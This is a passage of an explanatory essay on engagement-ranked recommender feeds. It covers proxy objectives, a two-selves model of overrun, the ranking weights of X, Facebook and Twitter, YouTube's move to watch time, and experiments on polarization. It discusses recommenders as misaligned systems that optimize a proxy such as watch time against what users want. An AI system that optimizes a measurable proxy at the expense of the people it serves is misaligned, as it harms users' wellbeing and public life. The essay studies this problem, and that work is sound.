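# Engagement-Optimizing Recommenders and the Limits of the Fairness and Alignment Framings

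## What engagement-optimizing recommenders are and why their harms are hard to classify

A recommender system is software that picks and orders items for each user from a large pool of posts, videos, songs, news articles or products. Usually the list is ready when the user opens the app, without her typing a query. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022), a review by researchers from universities, companies and civil society groups, uses this difference to distinguish recommenders from search. It also distinguishes recommenders from social media as a whole, because a platform's effects depend on much besides the ranking, including how it displays posts and what controls it offers. Most research on harm has studied social media use in general, which limits what the evidence can show about recommenders.

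The earliest recommenders used people's stated opinions. In the mid-1990s, a system called GroupLens collected single-keystroke ratings of posts from readers of Usenet, then the internet's main discussion forum, and predicted each reader's ratings from those of similar readers. As Partnership on AI's *Beyond Engagement* recounts, designers found it difficult to get people to rate everything they read or watched, so they turned to data on people's behaviour. By the mid-2000s, Google News was choosing stories based on a reader's click history.

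Engagement means measured user behaviour such as clicks, reactions, comments, shares and watch time. Stray and colleagues qualify their definition by adding that designers pick these behaviours because they think the behaviours correlate with value to the user, the platform or somebody else. Most large feeds now order items chiefly by predicted engagement, with different weights for different actions.

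Companies have good reasons to rank by engagement. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that in experiments, users of engagement-ranked feeds consistently spend more time on the platform and are more likely to keep coming back than users of chronological feeds. Time and return visits bring in advertising money, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Better Feeds*, a 2025 report by an expert working group, adds that companies reward product teams for short-term gains in usage. Users may benefit too. In an interview for Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement*, Jonathan Stray argued that somebody who returns to a product for months or years is probably getting something out of it.

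Engagement is a proxy objective, meaning a measurable quantity that a system optimizes in place of what its designers or users want. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) compares proxies to standardized tests in schools, where the score stands in for education and pupils can learn to pass the test without learning the material. In a feed, the proxy fails whenever people engage with things they do not value. *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value* (Milli, Belli and Hardt, 2020) gives the examples of a user who replies to a post because it made her angry and one who watches addictive videos out of temptation. Clickbait is a familiar result, since a headline can attract clicks whether or not the article is worth reading.

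### A user who watches more than she wants

Suppose a woman opens a video app at eleven at night, meaning to watch for ten minutes. She puts the phone down at half past twelve and wishes she had gone to sleep earlier. The platform records ninety minutes of watch time, and a system that optimizes watch time counts the evening as a success.

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares a recommender's user to a party guest who empties a bowl of potato chips. The host sees the empty bowl, concludes that the guest loves chips, and refills it, but the guest may have been hoping someone would take the bowl away.

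Their mathematical model splits the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. Each item has probability *p* of appealing to the impulsive self, in which case the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave. Otherwise, the reflective self decides. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user will watch an average of *p*/(1 − *p*) more items before she gets a chance to stop. That average is one item if half of them appeal to the impulsive self, and nine if nine in ten do.

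Sessions therefore grow longer both when the videos get better and when they get harder to put down, and the platform cannot tell which has happened from session length alone. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the platform cares only about the user's welfare, and that the problem arises because it infers her wishes from her behaviour. They accept that some engaging content is harmless, as when a host refills a bowl of salad rather than chips. They also treat the reflective self's preferences as the real ones, and a reader who thinks people are often too severe about their own pleasures could reject that philosophical choice.

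Evidence on regret broadly fits the story. In *Before You Scroll Again*, Ahmed, Enkmann and colleagues (2026) followed 21 people, mostly undergraduates, for a week and surveyed them about 1,445 social media sessions. The gap between intended and perceived time spent predicted regret about twice as strongly as session length did (coefficients of 0.76 and 0.36). With both in the same model, the coefficient for length fell to 0.18. The sample is very small, and participants reported both the overrun and the regret themselves, so a bad mood could have raised both. But a much larger earlier study that Ahmed and colleagues cite, covering 86,402 sessions of app use, found that duration did not predict how problematic a session felt. Time spent is therefore a poor measure of harm as well as of value.

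One regretted evening is a small loss, but the total across hundreds of millions of users might be large. Such harm is called diffuse because it is spread over so many people that few can show a large loss of their own. Vendrov and Nixon tried to estimate its size in *Aligning Recommender Systems as Cause Area*, an essay for readers deciding where charitable effort does the most good. They took the time people spend on recommender-driven platforms to be 2.4 billion hours a day, or 100 million person-years every year, and assumed that better feeds would make that time 1 percent better. The annual loss is then equivalent to a million years of healthy life. For someone who scrolls for an hour a day, it is equivalent to 36 seconds a day.

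The arithmetic illustrates what a diffuse harm could look like, but it is not evidence of the harm's size. The 1 percent is an assumption, and Vendrov wrote that he had very low confidence that the numbers meant anything. A note added to the essay in 2021 concedes that the evidence for concrete harms directly attributable to recommenders was "quite weak and speculative".

### Who bears the harm

The harms that critics of engagement ranking name most often are compulsive use, lower wellbeing and polarization. Critics tend to list these harms together, but they affect different people, and researchers dispute the size of each.

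Compulsive use falls mainly on the user. Psychologists call it problematic social media use, which Ahmed and colleagues, following earlier work, define as "compulsive and addictive patterns of use that lead to distress or impairment". Some researchers explain it as a behavioural addiction sustained by a near-endless supply of small rewards, others as a habit cued by notifications and app icons. On both accounts, use becomes a problem when it keeps defeating the user's own goals, so she is best placed to recognise it. For some people the loss is severe and concentrated. It is harder to say how much of it to blame on the ranking, because broadcast television shows everyone the same programme and, as Stray and colleagues point out, researchers have found it addictive in a similar sense.

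Lower wellbeing also starts with the user, but it is a separate harm. A person can use an app for only the half hour she intended and feel worse about her life, or use it for longer than she intended every night and report that she is content. Lower wellbeing also affects other people, for instance when she spends less time with them. In one experiment that Stray and colleagues review, people who deactivated their social media accounts for four weeks spent more time in offline interactions and reported better subjective wellbeing. Recommenders can affect strangers too, as when a feed sends crowds to a formerly obscure place whose residents may never have opened the app. Findings on wellbeing conflict, partly because scholars disagree about what wellbeing is. Studies have measured it by self-esteem, life satisfaction, social capital and even user satisfaction, and most could not separate the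 effect of the ranking from the effects of the rest of the platform.

Polarization, a mass hardening of political divisions, is a harm to public life that also affects people who have no account. It may concern opinions on issues or feelings towards the other side. No user can point to it as a loss of her own, and every user could be satisfied with her feed while the country became harder to govern, so surveys of user satisfaction might never detect it. The evidence on whether social media causes polarization is mixed. Stray and colleagues note that polarization in the United States began rising decades before social media existed. They also describe an experiment in which American users who stayed off social media became slightly less polarized on issues, and an attempted replication in Bosnia and Herzegovina in which hostility between ethnic groups increased.

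### Two framings and a puzzle

Researchers who study the social effects of AI have several ways of describing how a system has gone wrong. Two of them, fairness and alignment, have become large research fields.

Fairness research examines whether a system treats groups unequally, usually groups that differ by a protected characteristic, a trait such as race or sex on which the law forbids discrimination. *Fairness-in-the-Workflow* (Yan, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes a dominant approach in which a system is fair to the extent that it produces similar outcomes for different groups. Researchers check this with a group fairness measure, a statistic that compares a system's outcomes or errors between groups. For recommenders, this may mean that women and men get equally accurate recommendations, or that creators from under-represented groups get an equitable share of exposure. *Offline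 Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2026) says the most common definition of fairness for users is more equal effectiveness across users or types of user. A job site that keeps showing irrelevant vacancies to one group of applicants clearly fails this standard.

Alignment is the problem of making an AI system pursue what the relevant people want or value. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) defines it as creating or modifying AI to meet "intended behaviour, goals, and values", which leaves open whose intentions count. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses the economics term "principal" for the person or organisation on whose behalf a system acts, which may be the user, the designer or the company. The paper calls content recommendation "perhaps the clearest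 demonstration" of the harm that comes from a gap between what people can specify and what they want. In this framing, watch time is the proxy objective and the woman's lost sleep is a harm caused by optimizing it.

Each framing has difficulty with the feed. In the case of fairness, suppose two groups of users both rate their lives at 7 out of 10, and a change to the ranking lowers both to 6. The gap between the groups stays at zero, so a measure based on the gap doesn't detect the decline. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) argue more generally in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* that most fairness methods measure only disparities and ignore absolute welfare, so a system can satisfy them by making every group worse off. As a remedy, they propose minimum standards of performance for each group.

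The claim that fairness measures miss the harm of engagement-ranked feeds is an inference from how the measures work, and it holds only to the extent that the harm is even across groups. If a feed hurts girls more than boys, a fairness measure could detect the disparity. But it would capture only the difference, and a platform could close that gap by making the feed worse for boys.

The alignment framing is hard to apply because it requires choosing whose goals the system should serve. If Cunningham is right about the experiments, engagement ranking makes people stay longer and return more often, so for a company that wants this, the system works as intended. Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026), in *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, observe that researchers use "alignment" for several different ideals. Under one, a system is aligned if it reliably does what its developers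 intend. Under another, it is misaligned if it creates or worsens undesirable trends in society, whatever the developers intended. A recommender that maximizes clicks as instructed can be aligned in the first sense and misaligned in the second. Someone who calls the feed misaligned may therefore be reporting a technical fault or objecting to what the company wants, as people did long before AI.

Treating the user as the principal helps classify compulsive use, because she can say afterwards that she did not want the extra eighty minutes. It helps less with polarization, where what she wants from her feed may differ from what is good for public life. It is also impossible to tell from the ranking alone which kind of failure has occurred, because two companies could run the same feed for different reasons. If one ran it to sell advertising and the other because it sincerely believed that long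 sessions meant happy users, only the second company's system would be misaligned with its owner.

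## How clicks and watch time become a ranking

X (formerly Twitter) has made more of its ranking system public than its rivals have. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (February 2026) described X as the only major social network to have open-sourced parts of its recommendation algorithm, and X has released far more since. Its "For You" feed is therefore the easiest to follow from start to finish.

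### From a pool of posts to a feed

X has too many posts to run a large model on each one, so it first picks a few thousand candidates. According to X (2026), some of these come from accounts the user follows. To find the rest, one neural network converts the user's profile and past engagement into a list of numbers, a second does the same for each post, and the system retrieves the posts whose numbers best match the user's. Filters then remove duplicates, posts the user has already seen and posts by people the user has blocked. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes the same split at YouTube, with one model to find candidates and another to rank them.

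Next, a larger model estimates the probability that the user will like, reply to, share, click on or report each remaining post, among other responses. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blogger's AI-assisted reading of the code X released in August 2026, counts about sixty predictions per post. A few of them are amounts, such as how many seconds she will spend looking at the post.

The system then combines the predictions into one number:

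score = w₁ × P(action₁) + w₂ × P(action₂) + w₃ × P(action₃) + …

Each P is the predicted probability that the user takes an action, and each w is the weight the platform gives that action. Unwelcome actions, such as blocking the author, have negative weights. TikTok has used a similar formula, which Ben Smith described in the New York Times in 2021 from an internal document. It added up predicted likes, comments and playing time, each multiplied by a value.

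Suppose a user's candidate posts include a friend's holiday photo and a stranger's complaint about parking fines. She is more likely to like the photo but more likely to comment on the complaint. A like has a weight of 1, and the platform is deciding whether to give a comment a weight of 5 or 15.

| Post | P(like) | P(comment) | Score if a comment counts 5 | Score if a comment counts 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
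| Holiday photo | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| Parking complaint | 0.08 | 0.03 | 0.23 | 0.53 |

The photo ranks first at a weight of 5, the two posts tie at 6, and the complaint ranks first at 15. The order changes because somebody at the company chose a different weight, while the posts and the user's likely behaviour stay the same.

In its May 2026 documentation, X reports having eliminated "every single hand-engineered feature", so the model learns which facts about a user and a post help predict the user's behaviour. But someone must still choose how many likes a comment is worth, because predictions of behaviour cannot settle that.

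After scoring the posts, the system adjusts their order. JOPR describes several adjustments in X's code. If one author has several posts among the candidates, the system multiplies the score of the *k*-th extra post by 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, so the second post keeps 62.5 percent of its score and the third about 44 percent. Posts from accounts the user does not follow keep 75 percent of their score. The system may move one little-seen post by a small account to around fifteenth place, and it spreads out similar posts. It selects 50 posts but shows 35, so it has spares if safety checks remove some. Placing the advertisements can change the order again.

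Finally, the platform logs what the user does with the posts she sees, and engineers use the logs to train later versions of the model. The logs don't show how she would have responded to posts she never saw. If the model wrongly expects her to ignore a kind of post, that kind may stay out of her feed, and so out of the data that could correct the mistake. Giving little-seen posts a trial place in the feed is one way to collect the missing data. This feedback loop might also change what she wants, particularly if the system optimizes over months instead of one visit, but the weighted sum can rank posts badly even for a user whose wants never change.

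### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

YouTube optimized its early recommendations for clicks. Misleading titles and thumbnails might lead someone looking for highlights of a tennis match to click on four wrong videos before finding the right one, and a system that optimizes for clicks would count all five as successes.

In 2012 YouTube began to rank by watch time instead. Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering there, recalled in a 2021 company blog post that views immediately fell by 20 percent. YouTube accepted the loss because it believed watch time was a better sign of value to the viewer.

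By 2016 the company was predicting watch time with an adaptation of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the odds of an event, meaning the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not. Ordinary logistic regression trained on clicks would estimate the odds of a click. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* describes a version that weights each clicked video in the training data in proportion to how long the user watched it, and gives each video she passed over a weight of one.

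The weighting turns the odds into an estimate of watch time. Suppose YouTube shows a video *N* times, which leads to *k* clicks and a total watch time of *T*. The model learns odds of *T*/(*N* − *k*), while the average watch time per showing is *T*/*N*. These are nearly equal when clicks are rare, because *N* − *k* is then close to *N*. With 1,000 showings and 50 clicks that each lead to four minutes of viewing, the odds are 200/950, or 0.21, and the true average is 0.20 minutes. The approximation gets worse as clicks become more common. If one showing in five led to a click, the estimate would be 25 percent too high.

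A summary of *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016) reports that deep networks predicted watch time better than earlier linear and tree-based methods. Better predictions had no bearing on whether watch time was a good proxy. Ranking by watch time penalizes a video with a misleading thumbnail, because viewers leave, but it doesn't penalize a video that keeps somebody up until half past twelve.

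### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In January 2018, Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that the feed's ranking would favour "meaningful social interactions", mainly with friends and family, over passive viewing of videos and news. He said he expected people to spend less time on Facebook as a result.

The weights became public three years later, when Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz described leaked internal documents in the Wall Street Journal. A like was worth 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without added text was worth 5, and a substantial comment was worth 30. These points were then multiplied according to how the two people were connected. With 30 points for a comment, the parking complaint in the example above would score almost twice as high as the holiday photo.

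According to the documents, Facebook's researchers concluded that the change was rewarding outrage. Publishers and political parties had noticed which posts drew comments and reshares, and had adapted. One party in Poland told the company that the new ranking had led it to shift from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80 percent negative. This is the party's account of its own motives, and parties have other reasons to attack their opponents. Lars Backstrom, a Facebook vice president, told the Journal that people find ways to exploit any optimization and that the company had a team to deal with this.

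A later change at Facebook is better evidence that the weights mattered. Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus reported in the Washington Post in October 2021 that in 2017 Facebook had started counting each emoji reaction, including the angry face, as five likes. In September 2020 it cut the weight of the angry face to zero. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation and less disturbing content, and were as active as before. This suggests that at least some of the harm was not necessary to keep people engaged.

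### The weights Twitter and X published

Twitter released part of its ranking code in the spring of 2023. Messing's *What Can We Learn From Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?* called the release highly redacted but saw no sign that the published parts were fake. The weights were 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 75 for a reply that the author answered, so a reply counted as much as 27 likes. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* welcomed the heavy weight on negative feedback because it let users improve their feeds by marking what they disliked. It also warned that platforms often adjust their weights, and Twitter had already updated the published file once before the article appeared.

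In January 2026 Elon Musk, X's owner, promised to publish the new algorithm within a week and to do so again every four weeks (PPC Land, *X's algorithm source code drops*, 2026). Researchers told Engadget that the code X then released was not much use for understanding how X worked. A much larger release in August included the weights, according to a TechCrunch report quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*. The table shows some of the weights that Antipov took from the code for a Russian-language news report, *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (2026).

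| Predicted action | Weight in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Copying the link to share it | 20 |
| Replying, quoting or sending by direct message | 5 |
| Following the author | 4 |
| Reposting | 1 |
| Liking | 0.5 |
| Clicking an outside link | 0.2 |
| Opening a photo or video | 0.05 |
| Blocking the author | −31.2 |
| Pressing "not interested" | −43.2 |
| Muting the author | −58.8 |
| Reporting the post | −234 |

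The weights multiply the probability that this viewer will act, not the number of people who have already done so. Many readers missed this, divided 234 by 0.5, and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. X added a comment to the code the next day to correct them. The average probability of a report is less than a thousandth of that of a like. If a user has a 5 percent chance of liking a post and a 0.005 percent chance of reporting it, the like adds 0.025 to the score and the report subtracts about 0.012. A large weight may only compensate for an action being rare, so the table alone does not show which actions affect the feed most.

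The weights have kept changing. *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, an AI-assisted reading of the code from early December 2026 by an X user called Mick, puts the weight of a like at 0.708 and of "not interested" at −55.72. It also describes new labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks. According to X, a post labelled as fishing for replies gets no credit for the replies the model predicts. Mick could not confirm that the labels already affected the ranking, because one switch was missing from the public code. If they do, X is addressing the same weakness that publishers and political parties found in Facebook's formula. Once authors know that replies count, a reply becomes weaker evidence that a post was worth replying to.

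X's disclosures remain unusual. Outsiders know Facebook's 2018 weights from a leak, and neither YouTube nor TikTok has released a comparable list. Even with a complete list, it would take an audit to find out what a formula promotes in practice, because that depends on the posts people write.

### Why more engagement can mean less value

A platform could respond to all this by looking for better weights. Kleinberg and colleagues give a reason to think that the trouble goes deeper. In their two-selves model, introduced above, an impulsive self keeps scrolling and a reflective self judges the result. The full version has four symbols:

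- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self.
- *W* is what she would have gained by spending the same time on something else.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more.
- *p*, as before, is the probability that an item appeals to the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues call this the content's "moreishness".

A visit has two phases. In the first, the reflective self is enjoying the feed. This phase lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of *v* − *W*. The second is the overrun after she has had enough, which averages *p*/(1 − *p*) items. Each one costs her *W*, because she gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. Adding the phases together gives:

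utility = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

engagement = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

The reflective self also decides whether to open the app and stays away if she expects the utility to be negative, but the platform sees only the engagement.

Raising *p* lengthens the visit and makes it worse. If *W* = 1, *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8, for example, she wants five items and gains 2 from each.

| Moreishness *p* | Items viewed | Utility |
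|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

If a platform tested increasingly moreish content, engagement would rise from 5 items to 14 and then collapse. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only moreishness, engagement peaks exactly where the user's utility reaches zero. In this example, the peak is at *p* = 10/11, with visits of 15 items. A platform that maximizes engagement therefore leaves the user with just enough reason to come back. The model also accounts for heavy users who suddenly delete their accounts, since a small further rise in *p* makes a visit not worth starting.

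Moreishness is not always bad, because people often enjoy content that grips them. In another version of the model, an item's value rises with *p*. If *v* = 3 + *p* in the example above, utility rises from 10 at *p* = 0 to about 11.5 at *p* = 0.55, then falls. Engagement keeps rising past that point, so a platform that maximizes it helps its users at first and then hurts them.

Kleinberg and colleagues then ask when, in general, the content that maximizes engagement differs from the content that is best for the user. They prove that when the two differ, the engagement-maximizing content must be more moreish, or hold the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item, or both. The second case, such as a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done, can occur even if the user has no impulsive self (*p* = 0). Content with *v* = 3 and *q* = 0.8 then yields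 5 items and a utility of 10, while content with *v* = 1.5 and *q* = 0.9 yields 10 items and a utility of 5, so a platform that maximizes session length picks the latter.

Optimizing engagement comes close to maximizing utility when no available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly the same value. To state this precisely, suppose that *p* is never above some limit *a*, and that *v* always stays within *b* of some typical value *v*₀. The user then loses at most

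2*b* × (engagement with the best content for her) + *a*(*v*₀ + *b*)/(1 − *a*)

compared with the best the platform could have done for her. With *a* and *b* both at 0.1, a typical value of 3 and five items viewed, the loss is at most about 1.3, against an achievable utility of around 10. The loss shrinks to nothing as *a* and *b* approach zero.

These conditions concern the supply of content, and refining the engagement data cannot establish that they hold. Kleinberg and colleagues suggest that platforms survey users. If reported satisfaction rises with session length at first and then falls, the content is probably both valuable and moreish. Platforms can also estimate the overrun, and from it *p*, by asking users how long they had meant to stay. They warn platforms against minimizing the overrun for its own sake, since a user who never opens the app has no overrun.

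The model simplifies by treating the items in a session as independent draws from one unchanging pool and by reducing engagement to session length. X, by contrast, predicts dozens of actions, some of them negative. Negative signals help with posts that a user recognises as bad and bothers to reject. They probably help less when someone enjoys each video but later regrets the evening as a whole, because no single video gives her a reason to press "not interested".

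### Users who try to steer the feed

In that model the user chooses only whether to visit and when to leave. Real users also try to train their feeds, for instance by scrolling quickly past things they want to see less of. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) asks how much foresight users need for this to work.

One of his examples is a person who puts on music while working. Calm music would suit her best, but she also likes a singer whose songs are gripping and distracting. Her reflective self decides whether to start what the system offers, and her impulsive self decides how long she listens. She listens longer to the singer, so a system that maximizes engagement favors the singer. Other users really do want the singer, and the system must infer from her behaviour which kind of user she is.

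She can correct the guess by refusing the singer often enough that calm music becomes the better choice for the system. If she typically listens to the singer for 20 minutes and to calm music for 10, she has to accept the singer less than half the time. Each refusal leaves her worse off now, because the singer is better than nothing, and benefits her only through better recommendations later.

Whether the sacrifice is worth it depends on how far ahead she looks. Write *r*(calm) and *r*(singer) for what each is worth to her. When the other users' tastes push the system strongly towards the singer, Shirali proves that she will steer only if her planning horizon, counted in recommendations, is longer than

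*r*(calm)/(*r*(calm) − *r*(singer))

If calm music is worth 10 and the singer 8, she has to look more than 5 recommendations ahead, and if the singer is worth 9, more than 10. Steering is hardest when the tempting option is nearly as good as the one she prefers, though she then loses less each time she gives in. A user with a shorter horizon accepts whatever the system offers, and the system counts her acceptance as a preference.

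Shirali then adds a button whose only effects are to take the user a little effort and show the system that she pressed it. She can now reveal what kind of user she is while giving up less, because she doesn't have to refuse the singer every time. If pressing the button lowers her payoff by 1, then with values of 10 and 8 and the listening times above, the horizon she needs falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5. The effort is part of what makes the signal informative, since users who want the singer have no reason to press the button.

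The "not interested" option on X is a rough real-life counterpart, and the result supports the Knight First Amendment Institute's view that such controls are worth having. But the model assumes that the user knows what each item is worth to her, and that the system knows how each kind of user behaves. It also assumes that her reflective self decides whether to start each item. A user who also makes that decision on impulse could not carry out the strategy, no matter how far ahead she thought when she opened the app.

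## What experiments show about polarization, compulsive use and wellbeing

Models such as those of Kleinberg and Shirali show how ranking by engagement could leave people worse off. To find out whether it does, researchers have to separate three possible causes. The platform might cause harm through features other than ranking, such as showing people how many likes their friends get. Ranking itself might cause harm by showing people posts they would otherwise have missed. Or the harm might come from ranking for engagement in particular, in which case the same platform could do less harm by ranking posts for another purpose.

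Researchers test the effect of a platform by paying people to leave it, and the effect of its ranking by moving people to a chronological feed. To test the effect of the ranking objective, they would need to compare two feeds that draw on the same posts and differ only in what they optimize. A platform could easily run that experiment, but outsiders have had to approximate it.

Researchers usually report effects in standard deviations (SD), a unit based on how much people differ from one another. An improvement of 0.1 SD would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. To measure polarization, researchers often use a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate their warmth towards each political party from 0 to 100. Affective polarization is the gap between people's warmth towards their own side and towards the other.

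### Polarization: leaving the platform and switching off the ranking

Trials in which people leave a platform have produced inconsistent results on polarization. The 2018 American experiment described earlier and its attempted replication in Bosnia had opposite results. In a much larger American experiment, leaving Facebook or Instagram for the six weeks before the 2020 election had close to zero effect on polarization.

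*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports a parallel experiment run with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram. People stayed on the platforms, but some consenting users got a chronological feed instead of a ranked one for three months around the election. More than 20,000 users of each platform took part. Those with chronological feeds spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook they also saw less uncivil content. Their views on issues and feelings about the parties did not become measurably more or less polarized.

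Guess and colleagues reported that Facebook's ranked feed contained 40.9 percent less untrustworthy content than the chronological feed. During their experiment, Meta made 63 temporary changes to the ranking to limit false claims of voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, point out that Guess and colleagues did not report these changes. Readers might therefore have taken the 40.9 percent figure as a description of Facebook's ordinary ranking. Using separate data from Meta, Bagchi and colleagues estimate that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24 percent while the changes were in force.

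If the changes had cut untrustworthy content by 24 percent throughout the experiment, the ranked feed without them would still have contained about 22 percent less than the chronological feed (0.591/0.76 = 0.78). This estimate is rough because the two teams defined untrustworthy sources differently and the changes covered only part of the period. Bagchi and colleagues did not measure polarization, but their criticism affects the polarization result indirectly, since an unusually clean ranked feed may have differed less from a chronological feed than Facebook's normal one would.

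Another reason not to conclude from this experiment that ranking has no political effect is that its participants had already used ranked feeds for years, and switching the ranking off might not undo its effects. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, tested this by switching the ranking on for some users and off for others. They recruited active American users of X in the summer of 2023, when people could choose between a ranked and a chronological feed, and randomly assigned each person to one of the two. After about seven weeks, 4,965 people completed the final survey, about a quarter of whom had used the chronological feed before the experiment.

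Moving people from the chronological feed to the ranked one made them more engaged (by 0.14 SD) and more conservative on policy and current events (by 0.12 SD). For example, 25 percent of them called the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 percent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Moving people the other way had no detectable effect on their opinions. Neither move changed affective polarization or party loyalty.

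The accounts people followed help explain the asymmetry. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking showed people about 20 percent more conservative posts, 27 percent more posts by political activists and 58 percent fewer posts by news organizations. Some of the people newly exposed to the ranking began following conservative activists. The share of conservative posts in their chronological feeds was then about 9 percentage points higher. People who switch the ranking off therefore still see much of the content it led them to.

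Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who choose a chronological feed may react differently from others in ways their data do not capture. The political effect appeared mainly among Republicans and independents. The experiment also cannot show whether the engagement objective produced the conservative tilt or X introduced it in some other way. An earlier study they cite found that Twitter's ranking already favoured right-wing content in 2016, so Elon Musk's purchase of the company cannot be the whole explanation.

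### What Twitter's engagement ranking promoted

An audit of Twitter comes closer to testing the objective. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) recruited 806 American users in February 2023 and collected the first ten tweets in each user's engagement-ranked feed, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts that user followed. The users saw the two sets mixed and answered questions about every tweet, including how it made them feel, whether it expressed hostility towards a political side and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

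The engagement ranking picked tweets that expressed more anger (by 0.47 SD), more partisanship (0.24 SD) and more hostility towards the other side (0.24 SD). Readers felt worse about the other side after reading them (0.17 SD) and slightly better about their own (0.08 SD). Milli and colleagues had predicted that the ranked tweets would leave people happier and less angry, because companies test whether their rankings keep users coming back. Readers felt somewhat happier, but also angrier, sadder and more anxious.

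People slightly preferred the ranked tweets overall (by 0.06 SD), but they rated the political tweets in the ranked set lower than those in the chronological set (by 0.18 SD). Their stated preferences therefore don't explain why the ranking showed them angry political tweets.

In an exploratory analysis, Milli and colleagues built a third feed from the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated, keeping the ten they most wanted to see. The pool of tweets stayed the same and only the selection rule changed, so this feed offers a small-scale test of the objective. It contained less anger and partisanship than the engagement-ranked feed and left readers happier.

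The feed based on what users said they wanted did much less for polarization. Almost all the reduction in partisanship came from dropping tweets by the other side, and almost all the reduction in hostility came from dropping attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as in the engagement-ranked feed, and readers' feelings about the two sides did not differ significantly between the feeds. Replacing engagement with what users say they want may improve their experience without making them any fairer to their opponents. A variant that chose the less hostile tweet whenever a reader had rated two equally did better.

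The audit measured people's reactions seconds after they read a tweet, and those reactions may fade. The participants were also younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. But the audit may understate the effect of engagement ranking. Facebook's researchers concluded that publishers and political parties there had learned to write angrier posts because the ranking rewarded them. If authors on Twitter have done the same, some of that anger will also appear in a chronological feed.

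### Reordering feeds to reduce hostility

Other researchers have changed real feeds without the platforms' help, using browser extensions that intercept posts before the user sees them. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this on X with 1,256 American Democrats and Republicans during the 2024 presidential campaign (*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, 2024). A language model scored each political post on eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices and opposition to bipartisanship. Posts that expressed at least four of these counted as hostile, and they made up about a tenth of participants' feeds.

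After three days without changes, the extension moved hostile posts far down some people's feeds and added them to other people's for a week. People who saw fewer hostile posts ended the week 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party than their control group, and those who saw more ended it 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. Piccardi and colleagues equate each change with about three years of the long-run rise in American partisan hostility. The version published in Science in 2025, *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, also reports a shift of about two points, with no detectable difference between the parties.

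The final survey took place the day after the experiment ended, so the results do not show how long the effect lasts. The 95 percent confidence interval is also wide, running from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees for people who saw fewer hostile posts. But most participants noticed no change in their feeds, which makes it less likely that they gave the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

This is good evidence that the order of posts can affect polarization, but weaker evidence that optimizing for engagement is to blame. Piccardi and colleagues infer that engagement ranking probably spreads hostile political posts, because political posts drew more engagement than other posts. But hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate ones. If that holds generally, engagement ranking may promote hostility mainly by promoting political posts of all kinds. Milli and colleagues did find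 more hostility in the political tweets that Twitter's ranking had picked, so it remains unclear whether engagement ranking also favors hostile political posts over moderate ones.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer trial, which randomly assigned 9,386 American users of Facebook, Reddit and X to keep their normal feeds or to receive one of five alternatives from September 2024 to February 2025. The research team designed two of the alternatives, and other researchers proposed the other three in a competition.

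- One moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- Another did the same and also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and expressions of moral outrage.
- A third replaced some political posts with ones that broke political stereotypes, for instance by showing liberals taking a typically conservative position.
- A fourth replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value.
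- The last added news from 95 credible outlets with varied political leanings.

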